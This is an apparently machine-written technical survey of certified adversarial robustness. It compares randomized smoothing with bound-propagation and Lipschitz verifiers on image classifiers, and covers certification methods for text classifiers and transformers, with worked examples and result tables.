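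The objection that norms don't match real attacks is harder to answer, since most published results use small norm balls. But verifiers can handle other input sets, and the competition already includes some. The ACAS Xu properties, for example, cover ranges of aircraft positions and speeds and specify which advice the network must or must not give. Proving these properties requires no test labels and no assumption about how much an attacker can change the input, because the properties describe the behaviour the designers want.

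## How do deterministic methods compare with randomized smoothing on images?

In the ℓ2 norm, randomized smoothing certifies far more ImageNet photographs than any deterministic method. In the ℓ∞ norm, it does well at small radii, but deterministic methods probably do better at large ones. The fastest deterministic certificates need only one or two forward passes, while smoothing usually needs thousands.

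### Smoothing with a diffusion model

Cohen and colleagues had to train their classifier on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoided this by putting a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier. The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, including the two networks combined.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model. Diffusion models generate images, but they learn to do so by recovering an image x from the mixture √a·x + √(1−a)·noise, for many values of a between 0 and 1. Smoothing's noisy copies have the form x + σ·noise. Multiplying them by √a gives the same mixture if

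σ² = (1 − a)/a

so the defender picks the matching a, rescales the noisy image, denoises it and classifies the result. Diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, so a noise level of 0.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 1 becomes 1, which gives a = ½.

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise over hundreds of small steps, but Carlini and colleagues got higher accuracy with a single step. Each further step adds noise, which can only destroy information about the original image.

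Two later methods try to improve on this. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, note that the denoiser estimates some of the noise incorrectly, so the classifier receives slightly wrong images. They search for the noise that causes the most damage and train the classifier on the resulting images. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, train one network to classify noisy images directly, without a denoising pass.

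### ImageNet in the ℓ2 norm

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet at three ℓ2 radii.

| Method | Parameters | Noisy copies per image | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LipNeXt* (Lipschitz network) | 2 billion | none | – | 22.4% | – |
| Carlini and colleagues | 552 million + 305 million | 10,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% |
| Lei and colleagues | a single network | 100,000 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% |
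| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 552 million + 87 million | 10,000 | 74% | 64% | 56% |

At radius 1, all three smoothing methods certify more images than LipNeXt even classifies correctly, which is 41.0%.

Training data explains part of the gap, because Carlini's classifier was trained on extra images while LipNeXt used only ImageNet. But Cohen and colleagues' 2019 smoothed classifier had no extra data either, and it certified 37.0% at radius 1.

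Randomized smoothing also outperforms the Lipschitz network at a smaller radius. Any image certified at radius 0.5 is also certified at 36/255, or about 0.14, so Carlini's classifier certifies at least 71.1% of images there, compared with 41.2% for LipNeXt. Even an ordinary ResNet with only 2,000 noisy copies reached 56.1% in a test by Zargarbashi and colleagues.

The two approaches are closer on CIFAR-10. With generated images added to its training set, LipNeXt certifies 81.7% at radius 36/255, about 0.14. Carlini's best classifier certifies 79.3% at radius 0.25, so it must certify at least that share at the smaller radius. At 108/255, about 0.42, smoothing is clearly ahead, with at least 65.5% against 55.8%.

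The ranking of the smoothing methods is much less certain. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so their 64% could easily be anywhere from 54% to 73% on the full test set. Certified accuracy also depends heavily on the classifier. When Lei and colleagues re-ran Carlini's method with a classifier of 81.4% clean accuracy instead of 88.6%, certified accuracy at radius 1 fell from 54.3% to 41.4%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported 53.0% at radius 1.5 in *DiffSmooth*, but Lei's re-run of that method with a different classifier gave 28.2%.

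### Converting an ℓ2 radius to ℓ∞

An ℓ∞ attacker can change all d numbers in an image by ε. The Euclidean length of that change is √(ε² + … + ε²) = ε√d, so an ℓ2 certificate must have a radius of at least ε√d to cover the whole ℓ∞ ball.

| Images | Numbers per image (d) | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2/255 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1/255 | 1.52 |
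| ImageNet | 150,528 | 8/255 | 12.2 |

Converting smoothing's ℓ2 guarantee into an ℓ∞ guarantee is wasteful. To cover changes of up to two grey levels in every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image, the ℓ2 guarantee must also cover a change of 110 levels in a single pixel, which the ℓ∞ attacker can't make.

Smoothing can't certify the last row's radius of 12.2 in practice. With 100,000 noisy copies, it can't certify a radius beyond about 3.8σ even when the network gives every copy the same label. A radius of 12.2 therefore needs σ of at least 3.2, which is over three times the difference between a black pixel and a white one.

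### The dimension barriers

Three papers from 2020 proved that, in high dimensions, no noise distribution can do much better than the Gaussian for the ℓ∞ norm.

Suppose the noise is independent in every pixel, with standard deviation σ, and the base classifier depends only on an image's average brightness. An attacker who adds ε to every pixel moves the average by ε. But the noise in the average has a standard deviation of only σ/√d, because independent noise mostly cancels. If ε is much larger than σ/√d, the classifier can distinguish altered copies from unaltered ones almost every time, so the attacker can reverse the vote. The smoothing certificate is computed only from the votes, so it has to hold for this classifier too. The noise level σ must therefore be of the order of ε√d, as in the conversion from ℓ2.

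The three results make different assumptions:

- Aounon Kumar and co-authors assumed independent, identically distributed noise in each pixel. For a broad class of such distributions, they proved that the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d.
- Avrim Blum and co-authors allowed any noise distribution, but required the certificate to work for every base classifier. For a given lead in the vote, the noise must then have a standard deviation of the order of ε√d in 99% of the pixels.
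- Greg Yang and co-authors considered certificates that use only the shares of votes for each class. In high dimensions, these can't achieve useful certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radii beyond the order of 1/√d.

These limits don't apply to IBP or Lipschitz-bounded networks, because their certificates use the network's weights. A smoothing method that used more information about the base classifier could also avoid them.

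The barriers are also less severe for large photographs than the formula suggests, because extra pixels make certification harder only to the extent that they add detail. Enlarging an image sevenfold in each direction multiplies √d by 7, so smoothing needs seven times as much noise for the same ℓ∞ radius. But the classifier can average each block of 7 by 7 pixels, which returns the image to its original size and noise level.

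### Certified accuracy at 2/255 and 8/255

Published ℓ2 results can be used to bound smoothing's certified accuracy in the ℓ∞ norm. For example, Carlini's fine-tuned CIFAR-10 classifier has a certified accuracy of 79.3% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5. An ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 0.43, so certified accuracy at 2/255 lies between those two figures.

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
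|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP, 2026 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 35.5% |
| SortNet | 66.0% | 56.7% | 40.4% |
| Smoothing, Carlini and colleagues | 91.2% | 65.5–79.3% | at most 35.5% |
| Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 75.2% | 62.8–69.6% | at most 46.6% |

At 2/255, Carlini's classifier certifies about as many images as the MTL-IBP network, and probably more, and its clean accuracy is almost eight points higher. However, it has the advantage of pretraining on a much larger image collection. Without extra data, the best smoothing method in Carlini's comparison certifies somewhere between 60.4% and 70.6% of images, so neither smoothing nor deterministic methods have a clear lead.

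At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, deterministic methods probably achieve higher certified accuracy than randomized smoothing. Hedayatnia's 46.6% is only an upper limit because it is the certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1, and covering 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Hedayatnia's certified accuracy falls by about eight points for every 0.25 increase in radius. At that rate it would be about 23% at 1.74, well below SortNet's 40.4%.

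On ImageNet, smoothing does better than deterministic methods at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. Carlini's method certifies 29.5% of full-size images at an ℓ2 radius of 2, which is more than the 1.52 needed to cover every ℓ∞ perturbation of 1/255. De Palma's distilled network, trained with IBP bounds, certified 14.1% at the same ℓ∞ radius on images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The better method therefore depends on the size of the radius as well as the norm, so the common view that smoothing suits ℓ2 and bound propagation suits ℓ∞ is too simple.

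### Computing cost

The next table measures cost in forward passes through the network, or the equivalent amount of computation.

| Method | One prediction | One certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz-bounded network | 1 | no extra passes |
| IBP | 1 | about 2 |
| CROWN | 1 | roughly one per neuron |
| Branch and bound | 1 | one set of bounds for every part of the search |
| Randomized smoothing | about 100 | 2,000 to 100,000 |

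For a network with m layers of n neurons each, CROWN takes m²n³ operations and an ordinary prediction takes mn², so CROWN needs as much computation as mn predictions, or one per neuron. For seven layers of 1,000 neurons, that is the equivalent of 7,000 passes through the network. Smoothing with a separate denoiser runs two networks on each noisy copy of the image, so 10,000 copies take 20,000 passes.

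Lei and colleagues timed the certification of one ImageNet image on an A800 GPU. Cohen-style smoothing took 80 seconds with 100,000 noisy copies of the image, and Carlini's method took almost four minutes with 10,000. DensePure, which denoises in several steps and takes a vote on every copy, took 52 minutes. Lei's base model took 6 seconds with 10,000 copies. Using 100,000 copies took 53 seconds and raised certified accuracy at radius 1 only from 45.2% to 45.6%.

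These times are no worse than those of complete verifiers. The 2026 verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe allowed six hours per benchmark, or 3.6 minutes per image for a set of 100. IBP and Lipschitz-bounded networks are faster to certify than randomized smoothing, but deterministic methods in general are not.

A car camera that records 30 frames a second leaves about 0.03 seconds to process each frame. Lei's faster model would need about 180 GPUs to certify every frame, while a Lipschitz-bounded network produces a certificate along with each prediction. Cullen and colleagues note that smoothing's samples are easy to process in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce total computation.

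Smoothing offsets some of the compute it needs for certification by requiring less training. Carlini and colleagues trained nothing for ImageNet, and they can change the noise level without training a new denoiser. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt needs about 2.4 GPU-hours on H100s for each pass through the training data, and its team trained a separate network for each radius. But Carlini's method certifies only about 37 images in 2.4 hours on one A800, so a system that handles many inputs soon uses more compute on certification than it saved in training.

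### What each guarantee covers

A deterministic certificate applies to the network itself, while a smoothing certificate covers only the majority vote of the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input. Smoothing also requires unpredictable noise, so Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the system draws fresh noise for every query and that the attacker can't know it in advance.

Smoothing may also be wrong with probability α, but the defender can make α very small without drawing more samples. Suppose σ = 0.5 and 90,000 of 100,000 copies vote for the winning class. Reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a billion lowers the certified radius only from 0.632 to 0.625. For a unanimous vote, the radius falls from 1.91 to 1.77.

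When the chance that unlucky sampling produces a false certificate is one in a billion, a software bug is a much more likely cause. Even α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer in the 2026 competition. Smoothing code can have bugs too, but it is far easier to check than a branch-and-bound verifier because computing the certificate only requires counting votes and evaluating a short formula.

### Smoothing without sampling

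If the noise can take only a small number of values, the defender can try them all and count the votes exactly. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi used this idea in 2020 against patch attacks, in which the attacker can change everything inside a small square. Their method classifies the image from one narrow vertical band at a time, and each position of the band gives one vote.

An image 32 pixels wide has 32 bands that are 4 pixels wide, if bands can wrap around the edges. A patch 5 pixels wide can touch at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of them. Each changed vote can reduce the winner's lead by at most two, so the patch can't change the prediction if the lead is more than 16 votes. This certificate takes 32 forward passes, one per band, and has no failure probability. But Gaussian noise has infinitely many possible values, so this method doesn't give a deterministic ℓ2 certificate.

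*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces most of the sampling with a formula by treating the network as linear near the input. On CIFAR-10, it reports 81.0% certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 3, meaning that the sizes of all changes to the input add up to at most 3. The best earlier method in its comparison reached 29.2%. Because real networks are not linear, a result calculated this way is a proof only if it also accounts for the approximation error.

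Zargarbashi and colleagues also combine full smoothing with their calibrated test, whose guarantee holds only on average over many inputs. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the test alone accepted 56.1% of inputs, using one forward pass for each plus 50 to choose the label. Full smoothing certified 70.1% using 2,000 passes for each input. Running full smoothing only on the inputs that the test rejected raised the share to 72.4% and took 829 passes on average.

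## How are bounds propagated through a text classifier?

A text classifier first converts each word or character into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The network then adds, multiplies and applies activation functions much as an image classifier does, so the same bounding rules apply. The new problem for the verifier is to turn a set of altered texts into a region of numbers before applying those rules.

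Text has no natural equivalent of changing a pixel by a single grey level. Replacing even one letter can produce an unrelated word, as when "good" becomes "food". An attacker can also insert or delete words, which shifts the position of every later word.

Text is easier in one respect, because the perturbation set is finite and a verifier could run the classifier on every altered text. This is often practical for one or two changes, but the number of texts grows exponentially with the number of words that can change. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five options (itself and four substitutes), there are 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion. Checking them all at a million predictions per second would take three years.

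### A box around each word

Two groups applied IBP to text in 2019. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues let the attacker replace every word at once. Each word has up to eight near-synonyms as possible substitutes, and a language model removes those that don't fit the sentence. Film reviews in IMDB, a standard sentiment analysis dataset, have a median of 10³¹ altered versions.

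Giving all interchangeable words the same embedding would prevent substitutions from affecting the classifier's output, but Jia and colleagues found that chains of near-synonyms would then merge 19,122 of their 50,000 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

IBP for text classifiers encloses each substitution set in a box. For each coordinate of the embedding, the box runs from the smallest value among the allowed words to the largest. IBP then propagates the box through the network as usual.

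The box also contains many points that aren't words. Suppose the allowed words have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the network scores a word by x₁ + x₂. Both words score 1, but the box contains the point (1, 1), so IBP's upper bound is 2. The convex hull of the two words is the line segment between them, and every point on it scores exactly 1. A linear function reaches its maximum over a convex hull at one of the corners, which here are words. A verifier can therefore bound the first affine operation exactly by evaluating it at each substitute.

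Jia and colleagues use this by passing each word's vector through a small trainable layer before drawing the box. If that layer computed x₁ + x₂, both words would get the value 1 and the interval would have zero width. Without the extra layer, or with the box drawn before it, they couldn't train a convolutional network that was certifiably robust on more than 52.2% of their development examples.

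Propagating bounds through an LSTM also required new interval rules for products. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and updates a memory, and it multiplies its signals by "gates" that control what it keeps. The bounds on the product of two intervals are the smallest and largest of the four products of their endpoints, so [0, 2] × [−1, 1] = [−2, 2].

The table shows results for IMDB and for SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The attack is a genetic algorithm that searches for harmful substitutions.

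| Task and model | Ordinary training: correct under attack | IBP training: correct under attack | IBP training: certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, averaged word embeddings | 9.6% | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| IMDB, convolutional network | 7.9% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9% | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| SNLI, summed word embeddings | 40.5% | 75.0% | 72.7% |
| SNLI, attention model | 40.3% | 73.7% | 72.4% |

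The convolutional network's clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. For that network, certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took over three hours. The LSTM did worst, probably because its bounds pass through one more step for every word and can widen at each step.

A certificate's usefulness depends on the substitution set. Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, added pairs such as "he" and "she" to the sets, so that the certificate also covered swaps of gendered words. An IBP-trained network that predicts occupations from biographies then reached a certified accuracy of 71.1%. The paper's measure of gaps between men and women in the rate of correct predictions fell from 0.131 to 0.104. On a dataset of toxic comments, however, IBP training with the pairs produced worse fairness than IBP training without them.

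### Limiting the number of changes

Few attackers would replace every word, and a verifier that allows for this can fail to certify predictions that are robust to a few substitutions. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, allow at most δ substitutions. They take the convex hull of the original text and all texts that differ from it by one substitution, then stretch this hull away from the original by a factor of δ. The stretched hull contains every text with up to δ substitutions. For example, when δ = 2, a text with two substitutions lies halfway between the stretched positions of the two texts that each contain one of them.

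Suppose the margin is 0.8 and depends linearly on the embeddings of three words, whose worst substitutes lower it by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Any two changes lower the margin by at most 0.7, so the prediction is safe against two changes, but all three lower it by 0.9 and make it negative. A box includes all three changes at once, so a verifier that uses boxes can't certify the prediction even against two. The stretched hull gives a slightly better bound but also fails, because it contains double the worst single change, which lowers the margin by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, to exactly zero.

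Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, get the exact answer for a linear function. They use backward bounds like CROWN's to express the margin's lower bound as a sum with one term per word. A dynamic programme then takes the words in order and records the lowest margin possible for each number of changes. If dᵢ is the largest drop that word i can cause, the rule is

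g(i, j) = min( g(i−1, j), g(i−1, j−1) − dᵢ )

where g(i, j) is the lowest margin after j changes among the first i words. The first option leaves word i alone and the second replaces it.

| Words considered | No changes | 1 change | 2 changes | 3 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.4 | – | – |
| First two | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | – |
| All three | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The last row certifies the prediction against any two changes but not three. The number of steps grows only with the number of words times the limit on changes.

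Huang and colleagues trained shallow convolutional networks and tested them on every allowed alteration of the text. For sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), they allowed up to three typos, each replacing a character with a neighbouring one on the keyboard. One sentence had 1.4 million altered versions.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct under attack | Correct on every altered text |
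|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| IBP | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The attack missed errors on almost half of the sentences for the adversarially trained network, which had looked the most robust under attack. One such error came from changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times". With synonyms instead of typos, IBP training scored 76.5% on the exhaustive test and adversarial training scored 74.6%, a much smaller gap than with typos.

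Xu and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer on SST with up to six synonym substitutions. The LSTM reached 79.4% clean and 76.6% certified accuracy, and the transformer reached 78.5% and 77.4%. Certified accuracy was the same for one substitution as for six, which suggests that training had made the networks treat synonyms almost alike. On an ordinarily trained transformer, linear bounds certified 65.0% of sentences against one substitution and 38.7% against six. IBP certified 0.6% of sentences on that transformer, and no method certified more than 0.6% on an ordinarily trained LSTM.

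### Edits that change the length

A box belongs to a fixed position in the text. If an attacker inserts a word at the start, every later word moves one place, so the box for position five must also contain the word that used to be fourth. With several insertions and deletions, each box must cover many unrelated words.

*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) combines search with bounds. Its method, A3T, lets a developer describe the attacker with rules written in a small language. Each rule has a pattern to match, a set of replacements and a limit on how often the attacker may apply it. For example, a rule might delete up to two stop words (very common words such as "the"), which can turn "They are at school" into "They school".

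During training, A3T searches for harmful insertions, deletions, swaps and duplications. It then uses intervals to cover all the allowed substitutions for each altered text it finds. As with SABR, the resulting loss can be higher or lower than the true worst-case loss.

Zhang and colleagues therefore tested their networks by checking every altered text. In one test on SST, the attacker could delete two stop words, duplicate two words and replace two with synonyms. An ordinarily trained network classified 42.4% of sentences correctly in every version, compared with 51.0% after adversarial training and 59.8% with A3T. Clean accuracy fell from 82.4% with ordinary training to 77.7% with A3T. Checking every version is as good as a certificate, but it is practical only when few edits are allowed. For example, four deletions and one substitution in a text of 300 characters give about 20 billion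 versions.

A3T's bounds require the first layer to be affine, so they don't work for recurrent networks. A 2021 successor by the same three researchers verifies LSTMs against a small number of programmable edits.

### Lipschitz bounds for edit distance

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) adapts Lipschitz certificates to text. Levenshtein distance counts edits, which here are insertions, deletions and replacements of single characters. If each edit can change the margin by at most G, a prediction with a margin of 2.7G should stay the same after any two edits.

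LipsLev finds G by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a convolutional network's layers. Hidden layers contain vectors instead of characters, so LipsLev measures changes there with an edit distance for vectors. Replacing a vector adds the distance between the old and new ones, and inserting or deleting one adds its length. The embedding layer's constant is the larger of the longest embedding's length and the largest distance between two embeddings. A convolution's constant is the sum of the norms of its weight matrices, one for each position in the filter. Dividing each layer by its constant gives a network with constant 1.

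The next table shows results for networks with a single convolutional layer. The results for each dataset use the norm with which LipsLev certified the most texts against one edit. AG-News contains news articles in four classes.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | One edit, exhaustive check | One edit, IBP | One edit, LipsLev | Two edits, LipsLev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 29.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
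| SST | 69.7% | 45.2% | 19.0% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| Fake-News (50 texts) | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 75.3% |
| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4% | 61.5% | 31.4% | 5.9% |

LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second per AG-News text, while the exhaustive check took 29 seconds. IBP has no practical use here because it must run every altered text through the convolutional layer before it can compute interval bounds, which takes as long as the exhaustive check and gives a worse result. LipsLev's constraint on the network also lowers accuracy a lot. Similar networks without the constraint classified 86% to 89% of SST validation sentences correctly, but LipsLev certified none of those sentences.

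The 2025 paper's formula for G can give too small a value when an edit changes the length of the text. For example, suppose a 40-letter text alternates between two letters with embeddings 1 and −1, and a filter ten letters wide subtracts the last value in its window from the first and halves the result. The absolute values of the filter's weights add up to 1 and the embeddings are 2 apart, so the formula gives G = 2 for the sum of the filter's outputs after ReLU. Inserting a second copy of the 21st letter shifts part of every window that spans the insertion, so nine windows now output zero. The sum falls from 20 to 16, so a single edit changes it by 4, which is more than G.

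LipsLev's figures therefore do not yet prove robustness. In all twelve one-edit settings that Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested, the exhaustive check confirmed more texts than LipsLev certified, so there is no sign of false certificates. Nobody ran an exhaustive check for two edits.

LipsLev doesn't cover transformers either. Most of them use a tokenizer, which groups characters into larger pieces before they reach the network, so one typo can change several pieces. Standard attention also has no global Lipschitz constant.

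### Why attention is hard to bound

In a transformer, each token has a query, a key and a value, which are vectors computed from the text. Attention multiplies one token's query by every token's key to get scores, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values.

An affine layer multiplies an uncertain input by fixed weights, but in attention the queries and keys both depend on the altered text, so the verifier has to bound a product of two uncertain quantities. It has to do this again when the softmax weights multiply the values.

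Softmax causes a further problem because each weight depends on all the scores. With two tokens whose scores lie between −1 and 1, each weight can range from 0.12 to 0.88. If both tokens' values equal 1, the true output is always 1, because the weights add up to 1. But interval arithmetic bounds each weight separately and gives an output range of 0.24 to 1.76.

DeepT, a verifier that Gregory Bonaert and co-authors published in 2021, extends zonotopes to transformers. For example, suppose a query is q = 1 + e and a key is k = e, where e is a noise term between −1 and 1. Their product is e + e². Since e² lies between 0 and 1, a zonotope can replace it with ½ + ½e′, where e′ is a new noise term. This gives the range [−1, 2], while intervals give [−2, 2] and the true range is [−0.25, 2]. DeepT's multi-norm zonotopes can also limit the combined size of several noise terms, which lets them represent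 an ℓ1 or ℓ2 ball without first enclosing it in a box.

### Two planes for one product

Zhouxing Shi and co-authors extended linear relaxation to transformers in 2020. The graph of qk is a saddle-shaped surface, and their verifier encloses it between two planes. With q in [0, 2] and k in [−1, 1], their upper plane is

qk ≤ q

This holds because q − qk = q(1 − k), and neither factor can be negative. But there is a second valid upper plane:

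qk ≤ −q + 2k + 2

Here the difference between the two sides is (2 − q)(1 + k), which can't be negative either.

Each plane is exact where the other is loosest. At q = 2 and k = −1, the product is −2, and the first plane gives 2 while the second gives −2. At q = 0 and k = 1, the product is 0, and the first plane gives 0 while the second gives 4. The better choice depends on the later layers. If one of them computes qk + q − 2k, whose true maximum is 2, the first plane gives an upper bound of 6 and the second gives 2.

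Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the planes in a method called BuFFeT. The smaller of two planes P₁ and P₂ equals P₁ − ReLU(P₁ − P₂), so a verifier can relax this expression like any other ReLU. Replacing the ReLU with a line of slope α gives

qk ≤ (1 − α)P₁ + αP₂

for any α between 0 and 1. In the example, α = ½ gives qk ≤ k + 1. BuFFeT does the same for the lower planes.

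One version of BuFFeT, r-BuFFeT, uses CROWN's smallest-area rule to set α to 0 or 1. The other, o-BuFFeT, adjusts every α by gradient descent to raise the final bound on the margin, as α-CROWN does for ReLU slopes. The rule in r-BuFFeT looks weakly justified, because a verifier that computes the areas from the intervals for q and k alone always gets the same area for both values of α.

Liu and colleagues tested ten transformers trained on SST and on Yelp reviews. Eight had one, two, three or six layers, and the other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. In each of 140 tasks per network, they looked for the largest ℓ1 ball around one word's embedding that each method could certify.

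With one layer, BuFFeT did about as well as Shi's verifier. With six layers, r-BuFFeT certified a radius up to 1.8 times as large as Shi's verifier did, and o-BuFFeT up to 3.6 times. For TinyBERT, the largest gain was about 2.7 times. r-BuFFeT sometimes did worse than Shi's verifier. On the six-layer SST network, Shi's verifier took 11 seconds on average, r-BuFFeT 13 seconds and o-BuFFeT 16 minutes. The paper doesn't compare BuFFeT with DeepT, so it doesn't show which is tighter.

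### What a ball around an embedding covers

These radii measure distance between embeddings, and most points in the space are not words. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a certified ball may contain few meaningful words, so a larger radius may not protect against any additional substitution. A close synonym can also lie outside the ball. Words with nearby embeddings can differ in meaning, so Jia and colleagues chose their near-synonyms from embeddings adjusted to keep antonyms apart.

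If a ball around a word's embedding is certified, replacing that word with any other whose embedding lies inside the ball can't change the prediction. In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) computed certified radii for convolutional networks and LSTMs, and searched for real substitutions that changed the prediction. In one example, "odd" lies within the certified radius of "strange", so the replacement is safe. "Timeless" lies beyond that radius but closer than the nearest harmful replacement the search found, so its effect is unproved. For some IMDB reviews, the certified radius around a given word was large enough to include every other word in the embedding space, so no replacement for that word could change the prediction.

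When only one word changes, though, a ball is unnecessary, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 50,000 predictions are enough to test every possible replacement exactly. BuFFeT's tests alter one word at a time, so they are more useful for measuring how tight its bounds are than as evidence of protection against substitutions. Bounds become necessary when several words can change at once, and for that case Liu and colleagues suggest using BuFFeT with boxes fitted around meaningful words.

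## Does randomized smoothing certify text better than bound propagation?

Randomized smoothing has produced the highest certified accuracies on text, mainly because it can certify large pretrained language models that interval bounds can't handle. When smoothing and interval bound propagation used the same small network and the same synonyms, their certified accuracies were within two points of each other on film reviews, but smoothing led by 11 points on a harder set of product reviews.

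Gaussian noise can't be added to words, so most text methods randomly replace, mask or delete words before taking the vote. The certificates work because if the original and an altered text can produce many of the same random copies, their votes can't differ much.

### Random substitutions

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) gives each word two lists. One contains the synonyms an attacker may use. The other, the replacement list, contains up to 100 related words, and the method adds noise by drawing one of them uniformly at random.

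Suppose an attacker changes "film" to "movie", and each word has a replacement list of ten words, nine of which are on both lists. The overlap is then 0.9. If the attacker changes several words, the overlaps multiply to give the share of random copies that both texts can produce. In the worst case, every other copy of the original voted for the winning class and every other copy of the altered text votes against it. The share of votes for any class can therefore shift by at most

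1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R

R is the number of changes, and each q is the smallest overlap between a word's list and the list of any allowed synonym. The formula uses the R words with the smallest overlaps. The winner can lose as much as the shift while a rival gains the same amount, so the winner's lead must be more than twice the shift.

Take votes of 0.75 and 0.25, with overlaps of 0.9:

| Changed words | Largest shift | Winner's lowest share | Rival's highest share | Certified? |
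|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.44 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 | 0.479 | 0.521 | No |

Ye et al. proved that the votes alone can't give a better bound, because some classifier with the same votes would shift by the full amount. They estimate the votes from 5,000 random copies, with at most a 1% chance of a false certificate. With two classes, allowing for sampling error raises the required lead by about 0.05, so two changes would still be certified.

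In SAFER's experiments, the attacker could change every word. If every overlap were 0.99, SAFER could certify against at most 68 changes, even with a unanimous vote. It can therefore certify a long review only if most of the words have an overlap of exactly 1. Words without synonyms have an overlap of 1, and so do words linked by a chain of synonyms that contains no more than 100 words, because they all share the same replacement list.

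Longer lists overlap more but include less similar replacements. For a convolutional network on IMDB film reviews, lists of 20 words gave 88.5% clean and 65.6% certified accuracy. Lists of 100 gave 88.1% and 81.2%, while lists of 1,000 gave 67.5% and 65.1%.

### Random masking

SAFER requires knowing which synonyms the attacker will use. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) removes this requirement with RanMASK, which replaces most of the words with a mask symbol and classifies what is left. If every word the attacker changed is masked, the masked copies of the original and altered texts are identical.

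If each copy of an h-word text keeps k words and the attacker changes d words, the probability that a random copy contains none of the changed words is C(h−d, k) / C(h, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 20 words and two kept, there are 190 possible copies. If the attacker changes two words, 153 of these copies contain neither, so the probability is 153/190, or 0.805. A vote share of 0.75 can then fall by at most 0.195, to 0.555, which is still a majority.

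The certificate covers any replacement for the changed words, including misspellings and unrelated words, but not insertions or deletions. For a text this short, a defender could classify all 190 copies and get a deterministic certificate, but a 38-word news item with four words kept has 73,815 copies.

Zeng and colleagues reduce the shift further by multiplying it by β, the winner's share of the votes among copies that keep at least one changed word. This would be valid if β were known for the words the attacker changes. But they estimate β with the winner's overall vote share, and an attacker can choose words that matter more than average.

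Suppose 124 of the 190 copies vote for the correct class, including all 37 that keep the first or second word. The estimated bound is 0.653 − 0.653 × 0.195 = 0.526, so RanMASK issues a certificate. An attacker who changes those two words could flip all 37 votes, leaving the correct class with 87 of 190, or 46%. RanMASK's published certificates are therefore not strict proofs. Setting β to 1 would make them sound, and would weaken them only modestly when votes are nearly unanimous. For the 38-word item, certifying five changes would require a vote share of about 95% instead of 90%.

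RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, had 91.1% clean accuracy on AG-News with 90% of the words in each article masked. RanMASK certified at least half of the articles against any replacement of five words. On SST, it certified at least half of the sentences against any replacement of two words at best, and clean accuracy fell from 92.4% with light masking to 83.3% with heavier masking. Sentiment often depends on a single word, which heavy masking usually hides.

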